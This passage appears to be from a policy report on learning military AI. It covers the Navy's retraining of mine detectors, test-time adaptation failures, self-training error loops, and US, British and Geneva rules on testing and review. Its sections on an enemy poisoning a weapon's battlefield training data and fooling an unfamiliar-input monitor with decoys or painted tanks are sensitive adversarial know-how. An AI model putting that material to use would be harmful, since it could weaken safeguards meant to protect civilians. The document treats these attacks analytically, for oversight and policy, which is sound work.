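The cycle starts when a drone's recordings reach the developers. Monitoring software from Fiddler checks the new data for distribution shift, as the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) describes in *Fiddler Labs — AMMO*. Another tool groups similar recordings so that developers can find new kinds of target faster, according to DIU's *Arize Ai — AMMO*. The developers, who include Northrop Grumman and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, retrain the model and compress it to fit the drone's small processor. Compression causes "minimal accuracy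 loss", according to DIU's *Latent AI — AMMO*, but even a small loss is one reason to test the compressed version as well as the original. After validation, the Navy sends the new model to the drones remotely when they surface.

Most of the publicity is about how long this takes. ExecutiveBiz reports the DIU's claim that AMMO's tools cut update time by 97% at an exercise in autumn 2023. The vendors give their own figures in Domino Data Lab's *U.S. Navy makes mine detection intelligence more trustworthy with Domino* and in a case study by Latent AI. *U.S. Navy improves underwater mine detection with Domino Data Lab*, a third-party summary of Domino's case study, gives different figures from Domino's own page. The table counts six months as 182 days.

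| Source | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIU officer, in Bloomberg | 6 months to deploy | Under a week | Over 96% |
| DIU, in ExecutiveBiz | Not given | Not given | 97% |
| Domino Data Lab | 6 months to deploy | 6 days | 97% |
| Domino Data Lab | 12 months to retrain | 6 days | 98% |
| Summary of Domino's case study | 6 months to deploy | 2 weeks | 92% |
| Summary of Domino's case study | 12 months to retrain | 2 weeks | 96% |
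| Latent AI | 6 months to update | "A few days" | 97%, also given as 18-fold (94%) |

These figures are not independent of one another. The DIU sponsored the project, the vendors sell the tools, and the 97% may have been calculated from the change from six months to six days. It is also unclear whether Domino's six days for retraining and six for deployment overlap or add up to twelve. A large reduction is plausible on any of these figures, but none of them shows how many more mines the updated models found or how much of the time was spent on testing.

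A shorter update cycle helps a great deal if the new models are good. In the previous section's invented example, a six-day cycle would leave about 2% of the enemy's vehicles unfamiliar by the time an update arrived, compared with 60% for a six-month cycle.

However, fast retraining still requires examples of the new target. Domino's chief operating officer told Reuters that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz "in a week rather than a year", but somebody would first need sonar recordings of Iranian mines. The Navy evidently thinks the approach is worth expanding, since it awarded Domino a contract worth up to $99.7 million in April 2026, a year after a $16.5 million deal reported in Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025).

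### Retraining in five minutes

In a US Navy trial near Hawaii in July 2026, helicopters dropped floating sonar sensors, and software called SensorMAX helped their crews identify what the sensors picked up. *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* (Peck, 2026) reports that operators on the ground labelled new sounds, retrained the model and sent a small update back to the helicopter by encrypted link. Lockheed Martin, which makes SensorMAX, estimates that each retraining takes less than five minutes.

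People still choose the label, so this is not in-operation learning. But the company's description does not mention a test between retraining and transmission. If there was none, the trial lacked an essential part of a supervised update, and an operator who labelled a fishing boat as a submarine could spread the mistake to the fleet within minutes. Five minutes is long enough to run an automatic test on stored recordings, but probably too short to collect several examples of the new sound from different distances. The operators would need those examples to find out whether the model had learned to recognise the vessel or just the recording.

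### Training on its own answers

Researchers have studied in-operation learning mostly with photographs of everyday objects. Continual learning is the study of programs that keep learning from new data without losing what they learned before. In test-time adaptation, a trained classifier adjusts itself while in use, without correct labels. According to the survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), the two main dangers are that the classifier loses its original knowledge (catastrophic forgetting) and that early errors compound because later updates build on them.

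Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, tested a popular method that uses two copies of a network. The "student" adjusts its weights to agree with the answers of the "teacher", and the teacher's weights then move slightly towards the student's:

θ_teacher,new = β × θ_teacher,old + (1 − β) × θ_student

With β at the usual 0.999, each update moves the teacher only a thousandth of the way toward the student, which is supposed to keep the teacher stable. But the original weights' direct share in the teacher is βⁿ after n updates, so it falls to 37% after 1,000 updates and to 0.7% after 5,000. By then the teacher is almost entirely a weighted average of past students, including their mistakes.

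The researchers ran the method on ImageNet photographs degraded with effects such as noise and blur. They went through the standard sequence of photographs once, then repeated it 20 times. They also tried a frozen teacher, which keeps its original weights while the student continues to learn.

| Classifier | Average accuracy, one pass | Average accuracy, 20 passes |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 18.0% |
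| Student with moving teacher | 27.3% | 7.9% |
| Student with frozen teacher | 28.8% | 31.3% |

Over the whole run, the adapting classifier was less than half as accurate as one that never changed. Adaptation improved accuracy by about half in the first pass, but accuracy began to fall after the second. A test that stopped after one pass would have shown only the improvement.

Sójka and colleagues measured forgetting as the share of images that the original classifier got right and the adapted one got wrong. In most of their experiments, this share kept rising when the teacher was updated and stayed level when it was frozen. In 21 of 40 long tests of four published methods, the adapted classifier ended up at least one percentage point less accurate than the original. With frozen teachers, this happened in three.

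Compounding errors also commonly lead the classifier to assign almost everything to a few categories. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) reports this on a set of photographs whose degradation changes gradually over a long run. In the hardest version, the original classifier was right 1.27% of the time, and one adapting method lowered this to 0.32%. In the easiest version, the same method raised accuracy from 34% to 43%.

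These failures do not always occur. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) tested three methods on 256 batches of small degraded photographs and found no sustained decline. The accuracy of one method, TENT, rose from 74.4% to 76.4% when a type of noise recurred. But 256 batches is a short run, and Lim and colleagues' runs went up to 110,000. Sójka and colleagues measured 20.1% accuracy for TENT over 20 passes through a set of the same kind of photographs, compared with 56.5% for the unadapted classifier. Run length is the most likely explanation for the different results, but the settings may differ in other ways too. Text classifiers can fail similarly. *CTTA-T* (2025) reports that every rival method collapsed on long sequences of hard tasks, while its own new method did not.

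This is only indirect evidence about weapons, because the photographs were often severely degraded and no one has published a comparable test on a targeting system. But the same mechanism can arise with any kind of data when a classifier trains on its own answers and no one corrects them.

### One loop, worked through

Suppose a weapon starts with 1,000 correct examples of targets. In each round, it adds 1,000 objects that it has classified as targets itself, and 10% of them are something else. After k rounds, the share of wrong labels is

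100k / (1,000 + 1,000k)

or 5% after one round and 8% after four. This assumes that the classifier keeps making mistakes at the same rate although it is training on worse data. The last column of the table makes the error rate rise instead, by half a percentage point for each percentage point of wrong labels already in the set.

| Round | Examples | Wrong labels at a fixed 10% error rate | Wrong labels at a rising error rate |
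|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 3,000 | 6.7% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 4,000 | 7.5% | 9.1% |
| 4 | 5,000 | 8.0% | 10.2% |

If the system's error rate stays fixed at 10%, the share of wrong labels in its training data approaches 10% and never exceeds it. If the error rate starts at 10% and rises by half a percentage point for each percentage point of wrong labels, the share approaches 20%. The half-point is an invented figure, and the result is sensitive to it. At 0.9 points, the limit would be 100%.

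The averages also don't show which objects are mislabelled. Random labelling mistakes partly cancel out, as described in the Lavender section, but a classifier tends to repeat its mistakes on the same kind of object. Suppose the 100 wrong examples in each round are all lorries under camouflage nets, and the developers' original data included 50 such lorries with the correct label. After one round, two thirds of the netted lorries in the training data are labelled "target". After four rounds, 89% are, even though only 8% of the target examples are wrong.

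Requiring a high confidence score before an object enters the training set would help only if the scores were reliable. Most of the Air Force missile detector's mistakes could have passed such a filter.

### Learning only from what it attacked

A weapon that learned only from the objects it chose to engage would get no examples of the targets it missed, even if every label were correct. Suppose 100 tanks stand in the open and 100 under camouflage nets, and the weapon finds and attacks 90 of the first group and 10 of the second. Netted tanks are half of all the tanks but only a tenth of its new examples. Training on these examples could make it better at finding tanks in the open and worse at finding netted ones, so the next set of examples would include even fewer netted tanks. The record of its attacks would still show no mistakes, because everything it attacked was a tank.

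The weapon can learn about false alarms this way if a later check shows what it hit. Many munitions destroy their own cameras on impact, so another drone would have to film the result. The weapon still cannot learn about the tanks it passed by. Mine-hunting drones return with their recordings, which people can search for mines that the software missed. For an attack drone, developers could approximate this by saving a random sample of the objects it ignored and having people label them.

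### Contamination by an enemy

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data to change what a program learns. To poison a classifier that developers train in a laboratory, an enemy has to get false examples past them or break into their computers. A weapon that learns in operation takes its training data from the battlefield, where the enemy controls much of what its sensors record. The enemy might want the weapon to stop recognising real targets, or to treat harmless objects as targets so that it wastes ammunition or kills civilians.

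Such an attack could be hard to notice because a new camouflage pattern or a staged scene can look like the ordinary change the system is supposed to adapt to. The attack could also make the system's handling of one kind of object unsafe while barely changing its average accuracy. People who label the data for a supervised update can also be deceived, but they can compare a suspicious scene with other intelligence and leave it out.

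Learning can go wrong even when nobody tampers with the images. Sójka and colleagues changed only the order of their test images, so that objects of the same category arrived together, and the adapting classifiers became less accurate. Frozen teachers reduced this loss of accuracy but did not eliminate it. A weapon could also see similar objects together, because columns of similar vehicles are normal in war, and an enemy has some influence over when they appear.

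### Copies that stop being copies

An army normally tests a few units of a weapon and applies the results to all of them. This works for software because every copy has the same weights. If each copy learns from its own flights, the weights diverge. Fifty drones that each updated their weights ten times a day would produce 15,000 new versions in a month, and none would still run the version the army tested.

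Lim and colleagues' results suggest how large the differences can become. They tested one adapting method, REM, on the hardest set of photographs, in runs that differed in the order and speed of the changes. Its average accuracy was 11.0%, with a spread of 9.9 percentage points between runs. The unadapted classifier averaged 14.8% with a spread of only 0.6 points, so the runs were about equally difficult, and most of the variation in REM's accuracy came from what the classifier had learned during each run.

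Divergence would also complicate an investigation. If one drone attacked an ambulance, investigators would need the weights that drone had at the moment of the attack, and a crash might have destroyed them. Testing another drone of the same type could produce a different result. Proposals in the Geneva negotiations to limit self-modification address this kind of problem.

### Why adapt at all?

A frozen classifier avoids these failures but becomes less accurate as the enemy and the landscape change. Supervised updates are an alternative, but they need a connection and people with time to label new data. An underwater drone may be out of contact for its whole mission, and jamming can isolate an aircraft just when conditions have changed. In Lim and colleagues' easiest test, an adapting classifier with regular resets reached 49% accuracy, compared with 34% for the frozen one. If a similar gain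 carried over to a weapon, using a frozen classifier could mean more attacks on the wrong objects.

Some adaptation carries less risk because it leaves the learned weights unchanged, so errors cannot build up from one batch of images to the next. Many networks rescale their internal signals using averages from the training data. They can instead calculate these averages from the current batch, which partly corrects for fog or a different camera, and discard them before the next. Sójka and colleagues found that this alone raised accuracy from 56.5% to 79.1% on one set of degraded photographs and from 18.0% to 31.4% on another. It made no real difference on a third set, where the objects appeared in a different style, such as drawings instead of photographs. The method therefore seems more useful against bad weather than against a new kind of decoy.

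### Fixed categories, tests and rollback

Developers could fix the list of target categories, so that a weapon approved for tanks could never add "lorry" by itself. This is sensible, but the weapon could still change what it counts as a tank. All the classifiers in the photograph experiments had fixed lists of categories, and some still collapsed because the boundaries between the categories moved.

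The rise from 7.9% to 31.3% suggests that freezing a copy of the original classifier and using it as the teacher protects those boundaries better. But a frozen teacher can hold back useful learning. With one method, CoTTA, the moving teacher reached 52.8% over 20 passes and the frozen one only 35.4%. When Sójka and colleagues slowed CoTTA's moving teacher down, it still beat the frozen one over 20 passes but fell well below it over 100. Choosing between the two teachers requires knowing how long the system will operate, which nobody can reliably predict in a war.

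Testing every new version on a held-out set of images can catch forgetting, but it can't show that the system has learned a new decoy correctly unless people have already labelled images of that decoy. Small losses are also hard to detect. With 500 test images and an accuracy of 90%, the 95% margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points. If each version may be at most one point less accurate than the one before it, accuracy could fall by ten points over ten updates without any version failing the test. Comparing each version with the original would prevent this, and testing civilian vehicles separately would make it easier to find a failure that affects only them.

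Rollback restores an earlier version of the classifier when something goes wrong. A simple form resets it to its original weights at fixed intervals, which raised accuracy from 0.32% to 9.77% in Lim and colleagues' hardest test. But each reset discards anything useful the classifier has learned since the last one. Lim and colleagues' own method, which reached 17.1% in the same test, resets only when the classifier's answers become unusually concentrated in a few categories. It starts with the layers nearest the output, where errors tend to appear first.

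Without correct labels, the trigger cannot distinguish collapsed software from a scene that really contains mostly one kind of object. If a detector reports only tanks, it may have collapsed, or an armoured column may be in view. Lim and colleagues found that unnecessary resets did little harm and often helped, so a trigger that errs towards resetting may be acceptable. Resetting after every mission would be simpler and would return each drone to the version the army tested, although the drone could still go wrong during a mission. If the army keeps the recordings, people can label them for a supervised update.

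## Testing and legal review in the United States and its allies

When the US Navy retrains a mine detector in six days, someone must decide how much of the earlier testing still applies to the new version. The main US rule on such questions for autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The Pentagon issued the original version in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The directive is internal policy, so the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress.

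### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense requires testing to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected in realistic environments against enemies who adapt. Its 2012 policy already mentioned adaptive enemies, and the 2023 version added that they would be "taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". A trial in which everyone walks upright past a sensor would hardly meet this standard, since Marines evaded DARPA's system by somersaulting and by hiding under a cardboard box.

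The directive requires weapons to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission. It sets no minimum number of trials and no maximum rate of false alarms, leaving thresholds for risk and reliability to a senior official.

An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack, including excessive harm to bystanders. An attack on a lorry that a classifier mistook for a tank fits this definition. An attack on a rescue worker labelled as a militant is a harder case, because the commander did intend to attack that person. If the labels define a target too broadly, a weapon can attack exactly what its commander selected and still kill a protected civilian. Such an attack may break the law of war, which the directive also requires commanders to follow, but a test that counts only unintended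 engagements could miss it.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. At the second review, the officials must confirm that somebody will monitor changes in the environment, the data inputs and the weapon's use. Some defensive weapons are exempt from senior review if an operator can stop them. Patriot in automatic mode would probably be exempt when it fires at missiles attacking a base, but it would still have to pass the tests. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review for urgent military need.

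### Retesting after a change

After a weapon's initial operational tests, "any further changes to the system" must undergo appropriate testing to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded. The Pentagon's director of operational testing decides how to apply this rule. It covers supervised updates because new weights change the software.

The directive has no separate rule for changes a weapon makes to itself by learning. On a strict reading, the words "any further changes" cover each of these, and the weapon cannot attack again until someone has tested it. That would effectively rule out learning during a mission. On a looser reading, testers could approve the learning procedure once and treat later updates as normal operation. The strict reading fits the wording better, and the looser one would allow a fleet of drones to diverge into versions that nobody had tested.

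Testers must also confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the software using new data. Fast updates help when an enemy introduces a decoy, but they leave less time for retesting. It is unclear whether testers should compare each update only with the previous version or also with the original, to catch small losses in performance that add up over several updates.

### An overdue update and a Senate bill

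On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, with a review every year after that. No update appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that are robust and controllable. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a rapid update, and asked how the Pentagon would limit the danger if the update shortened testing or reduced human judgement over the use of force (Gallego, 2026).

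The update could also change which software the directive covers. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the American think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. This would bring systems like Maven more clearly under the testing rules. But the error in Minab was in a target database, so reviewers would have to examine the data as well as the software.

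Senator Adam Schiff introduced S. 4697, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), on 8 June, and the Senate referred it to its Armed Services Committee. The bill would turn much of the directive into law, so a defence secretary could not rewrite those rules alone. It would go further than the directive by requiring tests to include a "realistic civilian presence", which addresses the shortage of civilians in data like Ukraine's. It would also end the exemption from senior review for some defensive weapons if they covered densely populated areas, and require the Pentagon to collect reports of failures in one place.

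Under the bill, a weapon could not expand its permitted targets without explicit human authorisation. The wording is less clear on whether this rule covers a weapon that keeps the same list of permitted targets but learns to classify more lorries as tanks.

### British policy and Article 36

The British Ministry of Defence published JSP 936 in November 2024. The policy applies to AI throughout defence, including decision-support software that is not part of a weapon, and covers each system from planning to retirement. It gives project teams and named senior officers duties based on five ethical principles, which include reliability and the mitigation of bias.

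Britain must review new weapons under Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon has to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. British military lawyers carry out these reviews, and the government does not normally publish the results. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews of autonomous weapons.

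Reviewers examine, among other things, whether forces can direct a weapon at a military target. For a weapon that relies on a trained model, the answer depends on where forces intend to use it. A detector that sometimes mistakes lorries for tanks might be acceptable in an empty desert but unlawful on a road full of civilian traffic. Lawyers therefore need false-alarm rates for the civilian objects found where the weapon will operate, and they can approve it with limits if testers have covered only some of those places.

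### When retraining makes a different weapon

Article 36 refers to a "new" weapon and has no specific rule for software updates. The International Committee of the Red Cross's 2006 guide to legal reviews of weapons includes weapons that a state modifies after approving them. American rules and proposals use several thresholds for when a modified weapon needs another review.

| Rule or proposal | Change that leads to another check |
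|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, testing | Any further change, with testing appropriate to it |
| Directive 3000.09, legal review | A modification of the weapon |
| Directive 3000.09, senior review | Algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ", so that the earlier approval no longer covers them |
| S. 4697, senior review | The same features "materially differ" |

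The list of changes that require senior review does not mention training data. Retraining a network on new images changes its weights, which contain the rule by which the weapon picks its targets. A manufacturer could argue that the algorithm is unchanged because the network is the same, but it makes little sense to exclude the weights from the "algorithm". It is harder to decide which changes to the weights are substantial.

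On one legal view, whether a retrained weapon needs a new review depends on its function. If it still attacks the same kinds of target in the same places, it is the same weapon, however often its detector is retrained. A good practical argument for this view is that a full review of every weekly update would either block the updates or become a formality.

The opposing view is that the legal opinion rests on test results from a version that forces no longer use. If the old and new versions each misclassify 50 of the same 1,000 vehicles, they are equally accurate. But if none of their mistakes overlap, they disagree about 100 vehicles, and the 50 that the new version gets wrong could all be ambulances.

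Reviewers could reconcile these views by deciding in advance which updates need a new review. They might exempt only updates that keep the same categories, sensors and region and do not raise the false-alarm rate for any type of civilian vehicle above a stated limit. They would still need a test set with enough ambulances to measure that rate.

According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September 2026 that bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same counter-drone system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Under the memo, lawyers should finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November.

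The memo also requires officials to reuse another agency's test results to speed up approval for commanders who face the same threat. A drone is a less risky target than a person, but the same drone can appear over a desert base or near a civilian airport. A learned detector's false-alarm rate may differ greatly between those locations, so reviewers should count a new location as a possible material change.

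### Three hundred trials without a failure

Suppose a weapon passes 300 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

Testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%, but only for the conditions they sampled. If 10% of real encounters are of a kind they never tested, the trials set no limit on failures in those encounters. In the worst case, the weapon fails every time, and the limit on the overall rate is

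0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109

or about 11%. This is not a forecast, since the weapon may cope perfectly well with the untested encounters. It is the lowest limit that the trials can support.

| Trials without a failure | Limit for tested 90% | Limit for other 10% | Overall limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 of the familiar kind | 1.0% | 100% | 10.9% |
| 3,000 of the familiar kind | 0.1% | 100% | 10.1% |
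| 300 of the familiar kind, 30 of the other | 1.0% | 9.5% | 1.8% |

Thirty trials in the missing conditions lower the limit far more than 2,700 extra trials in the familiar ones. The 1.8% figure combines two separate 95% limits, so the confidence that both hold is only about 90%. Keeping 95% confidence overall would raise the figure to about 2.3%.

The trials also have to be independent. If the 300 trials are ten passes on each of 30 flights, and passes on the same flight have a similarity of 0.5, they are equivalent to about 55 independent trials by the formula used earlier for Ukraine's video frames. The limit for the tested conditions is then about 5% instead of 1%.

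An enemy can also raise the 10%. Once soldiers find that a certain net defeats the weapon, they will use it more often. If half of all encounters involve untested nets, the overall limit rises above 50%, although neither the weapon nor its test results have changed.

### Operating limits and unfamiliar inputs

If testers have not tried a weapon in snow, commanders can forbid its use there. Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a set time and area and within other operating constraints, or else to stop or ask an operator. A weapon can check its altitude and the time quite reliably, though jamming may give it the wrong position. Limits that concern people are harder to enforce. For example, a commander may approve attacks on a road because it has no civilian traffic at noon, and refugees may arrive an hour later.

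Software that detects unfamiliar inputs can supplement these limits. The simplest version rejects objects with low confidence scores, which would have caught few of the Air Force missile detector's mistakes. Another version uses the features z that a network computes just before its final answer. Developers calculate the average features μ_k for each category in the training data, and the software measures the distance from a new object to the nearest average:

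d(x) = min_k √[(z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k)]

Here Σ describes how the features normally vary together, so an unusual combination of values can be far from every average even if each value is ordinary on its own. The weapon does not fire when d exceeds a limit.

This method depends on which features the network has learned to detect. If it does not detect the texture that distinguishes painted plywood from steel, a wooden decoy will have nearly the same features as a tank, and so a small d. An enemy could also paint real tanks in strange patterns so that the monitor stops the weapon from firing at them. That failure is safer for civilians, but it gives commanders a reason to switch the monitor off.

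A good monitor could substantially lower the limit on the failure rate in the earlier calculation. Suppose 100 of 1,000 encounters are unfamiliar, and the monitor stops 95% of those and 5% of the familiar ones. The weapon then acts in 860 encounters, only five of them unfamiliar. If the 1% limit still applies to the familiar encounters and the weapon fails in all the unfamiliar ones, the limit on the overall failure rate falls from 11% to about 1.6%. A monitor that stops only 30% of the unfamiliar encounters lowers it to about 8.5%.

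To establish the 95%, testers need examples of unfamiliar encounters. They can leave snow or a type of lorry out of the training data and check whether the monitor flags it as unfamiliar. They cannot do this with a decoy that nobody has thought of yet, and the monitor's success with snow is weak evidence that it would flag such a decoy.

### What self-driving cars show

American companies must report self-driving car crashes to a federal regulator, so outsiders know more about learned systems on public roads than about those used in war. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, uses an analysis of these reports, mainly from San Francisco, to ask how learned weapons might fail.

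In half of the self-driving car crashes in 2023, another vehicle hit the car from behind, possibly because the car had braked for an obstacle that did not exist. Another 33% followed unexpected actions by other people. Missed objects accounted for 10% and planning mistakes for 7%. Cummings writes that developers had anticipated only these last two groups. The more common problems emerged after the cars were on real roads.

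One crash shows why it is hard to list every situation in advance. A human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a self-driving car from the company Cruise. The car detected her and braked but still hit her. It then failed to detect her underneath and dragged her for about 20 feet as it pulled over. Its accelerometers had registered the collision, but its software did not connect this with the person its camera had just detected.

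Cummings is concerned that self-driving cars were hit from behind in 50% of their crashes, compared with about 30% for human drivers. These figures are shares of crashes rather than crash rates, so they don't establish that self-driving cars are hit from behind more often. If human drivers had ten crashes over a certain distance and self-driving cars had six, with three from behind in each group, both would be hit from behind equally often. The figures are better evidence that real roads expose failures that developers did not expect.

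Cummings concludes that militaries need physical test ranges and that developers who test only in simulation may never find some failures. Her conclusion is persuasive because detectors trained only on simulated images did poorly on real photographs. Her case against generative AI in weapons is weaker because it relies partly on tests of GPT-4, a model from 2023.

A physical range still differs from a city because the people on it usually follow a script, whereas self-driving cars encounter millions of strangers who behave as they like. Cars also return to the same streets, so a company can fix a fault and check whether it recurs. A weapon may get no comparable use until a war starts, and then opponents will look for its faults. Testers could partly imitate those opponents by paying independent teams to defeat the weapon, without telling its developers which tricks the teams plan to use.

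### What outsiders can verify

There is little public evidence that the Pentagon applies its rules as written. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2019 that it knew of no weapon that had gone through the senior review (cited in Human Rights Watch, 2023). In January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual weapons when asked whether any had gone through it.

This does not show that officials skipped required reviews, because some weapons are exempt and the Pentagon may have completed other reviews in secret. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, quotes an official saying that the department's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets". If so, there may have been few learned weapons to review. The same report describes unpublished targeting doctrine from April that anticipates systems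 in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor them, so the number of learned weapons could grow.

The full explanation for a waiver could also remain hidden from the public, even if Congress receives it. A provision summarised by ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, calls for the defence secretary to notify congressional committees within 30 days of a waiver and explain the reason, but it allows a classified annex.

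Cummings says the US government has significantly reduced its workforce for testing AI. Hegseth wants a new way of buying autonomous weapons that emphasises rapid testing and fielding, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. A Senate proposal would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own authority to conduct operational tests. Its staff would know the weapons well, but a command under pressure to field them quickly might be less willing to report that one had failed.

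Reviewers also need records of the training data. Directive 3000.09 requires data sources that the relevant personnel can understand and audit, but it does not prescribe a format. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes a rule, in force since 8 September 2026, that requires software teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. The rule concerns AI that helps programmers write code, so it may not cover the images used to train a target detector.

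A useful record of a target detector's training data would show when and where each image was taken, how the annotators defined each label, and how many images showed each condition and type of civilian vehicle. British companies may be unable to produce such a record for models they train on Ukraine's Avengers Labs platform. Unless Ukraine supplies the details, British reviewers will have to judge those models mainly by testing them on their own images.

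## The Geneva negotiations on data bias and self-modifying weapons

Directive 3000.09 and British policy bind only the armed forces of the countries that wrote them. Governments have discussed international rules in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and incendiary bombs. The treaty has 128 member states, and Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* explains that any of them can block an agreement because decisions require consensus. Delegates therefore spend a lot of time negotiating individual words.

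### How learning and data entered the talks

Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the talks to 2013, when the member states agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts. A Group of Governmental Experts later took over. In a 2018 paper, China described weapons that learn from their environment and expand their functions beyond human expectations. In 2022, it proposed treating such learning and expansion as one of five features of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. The other four were lethality, a complete lack of human control, no way to stop the weapon once it has started, and indiscriminate killing.

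If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, the proposal would ban almost nothing an army would want to buy. A drone that retrained itself in flight would be acceptable as long as its operator could recall it. The meaning of "beyond human expectations" also depends on what the developers expected. If they intended the drone to adjust how it identifies tanks, they could say that any adjustment, even a bad one, was expected.

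In 2023, the member states asked the Group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty (United Nations (2025)). The Group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised the draft after each round of talks. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), has three clauses directly about learning, testing and data. All three use "should", so they are recommendations. They apply to weapons that identify, select and engage targets without an operator's intervention, so they exclude decision-support systems like Lavender, the Gospel and Maven.

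### Is a classifier a mission parameter?

Under the first clause, states should ensure that a weapon cannot "significantly" change its own mission parameters, including through real-time machine learning, unless a human intervenes. The draft does not define mission parameters, but the preceding clause lists limits that people can set on the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. If these are the parameters, a drone sent to attack tanks must not be able to add artillery to its target list or extend its search to the next valley on its own.

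It is less clear whether the drone may keep looking for tanks but change its idea of what a tank looks like. Let s_w(x) be the score for "tank" that a classifier with weights w gives to object x, and let τ be the threshold for an attack. The drone attacks the objects in the set

A_w = {x in the permitted area and time : s_w(x) ≥ τ}

A commander chooses the category, the area, the time and perhaps τ, but learning changes w. Suppose 20 tanks and 1,000 civilian lorries use a road, and the drone would mark 18 tanks and 10 lorries as targets. After retraining itself on its own detections, it would mark 19 tanks and 60 lorries, putting six times as many lorries in danger even though the commander's choices had not changed.

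The draft somewhat supports the view that this does not change a mission parameter. A separate clause on legal reviews refers to a weapon's "target identification, selection, and engagement functions", so the drafters had a term for recognition but did not use it here.

On the other hand, the reference to machine learning would have little purpose if the clause did not cover classifiers. Learning seldom changes a search area or a time limit, but it can easily change what a weapon recognises. An order to attack "tanks" also means little without the rule for deciding which objects are tanks. This broader reading suits the clause's purpose better, though the narrower one fits its wording more closely. Negotiators could settle the question by adding target recognition to the clause.

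Neither reading covers supervised updates like those in Project AMMO, because people make them. The clause also does not specify how much a person must do to count as intervening. An operator who labelled one new sound and retrained a weapon's classifier in five minutes would qualify, even if nobody tested the result.

The clause on legal reviews could fill part of this gap. Under it, states should review modifications with a "significant impact" on target recognition, and it does not specify that a person must have made them. If it covers changes a weapon makes to itself, it would effectively rule out significant learning during a mission, as would a strict reading of Directive 3000.09.

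### "Significantly", "substantially" or "material"

Both clauses apply only to changes above a certain size. Acheson (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* that the word "significantly" in the machine-learning clause drew objections at an online consultation in January. In *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the March session, Stop Killer Robots opposes the word "significant" in the clause on reviews. Each state would presumably judge for itself whether changes to its own weapon were significant, and a state in a hurry would have a reason to call them minor.

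By the final session, delegates were arguing about the word "substantial" in the clause on modifications. The UN's automatic transcripts, published as *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), are unofficial and sometimes garbled, but the main positions are clear. The United Arab Emirates wanted to keep the word so that minor changes would not automatically lead to a review. Russia wanted to delete the clause as superfluous, while Pakistan said that reviews of modifications matter more for autonomous systems than for any earlier weapon. That afternoon, Britain suggested "material", which it said was a more familiar standard in legal reviews (United Nations). The chair used "material" throughout the next draft because he found "substantially" ambiguous (United Nations).

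The new word still leaves open whether to compare each version of a weapon with the previous one or with the version that lawyers approved. Only the second comparison would show when small changes have added up to a material one.

The United States proposed that states review a modification if it could make the weapon unlawful in all circumstances or substantially change when they may lawfully use it. This threshold makes sense for a classifier, because new weights matter most if they make a weapon unsuitable for use on a road with civilian traffic. However, a state would often have to test the new version to know whether it had to review the modification.

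### Which conditions should a test include?

The second clause recommends testing and evaluation, "including realistic simulations of their use in operational environments". Such tests could have exposed Maven's trouble with tanks in snow if they had included snow. Unlike Directive 3000.09, the clause does not mention enemies who adapt. It also does not call for the simulations to include civilians, as the Senate bill would.

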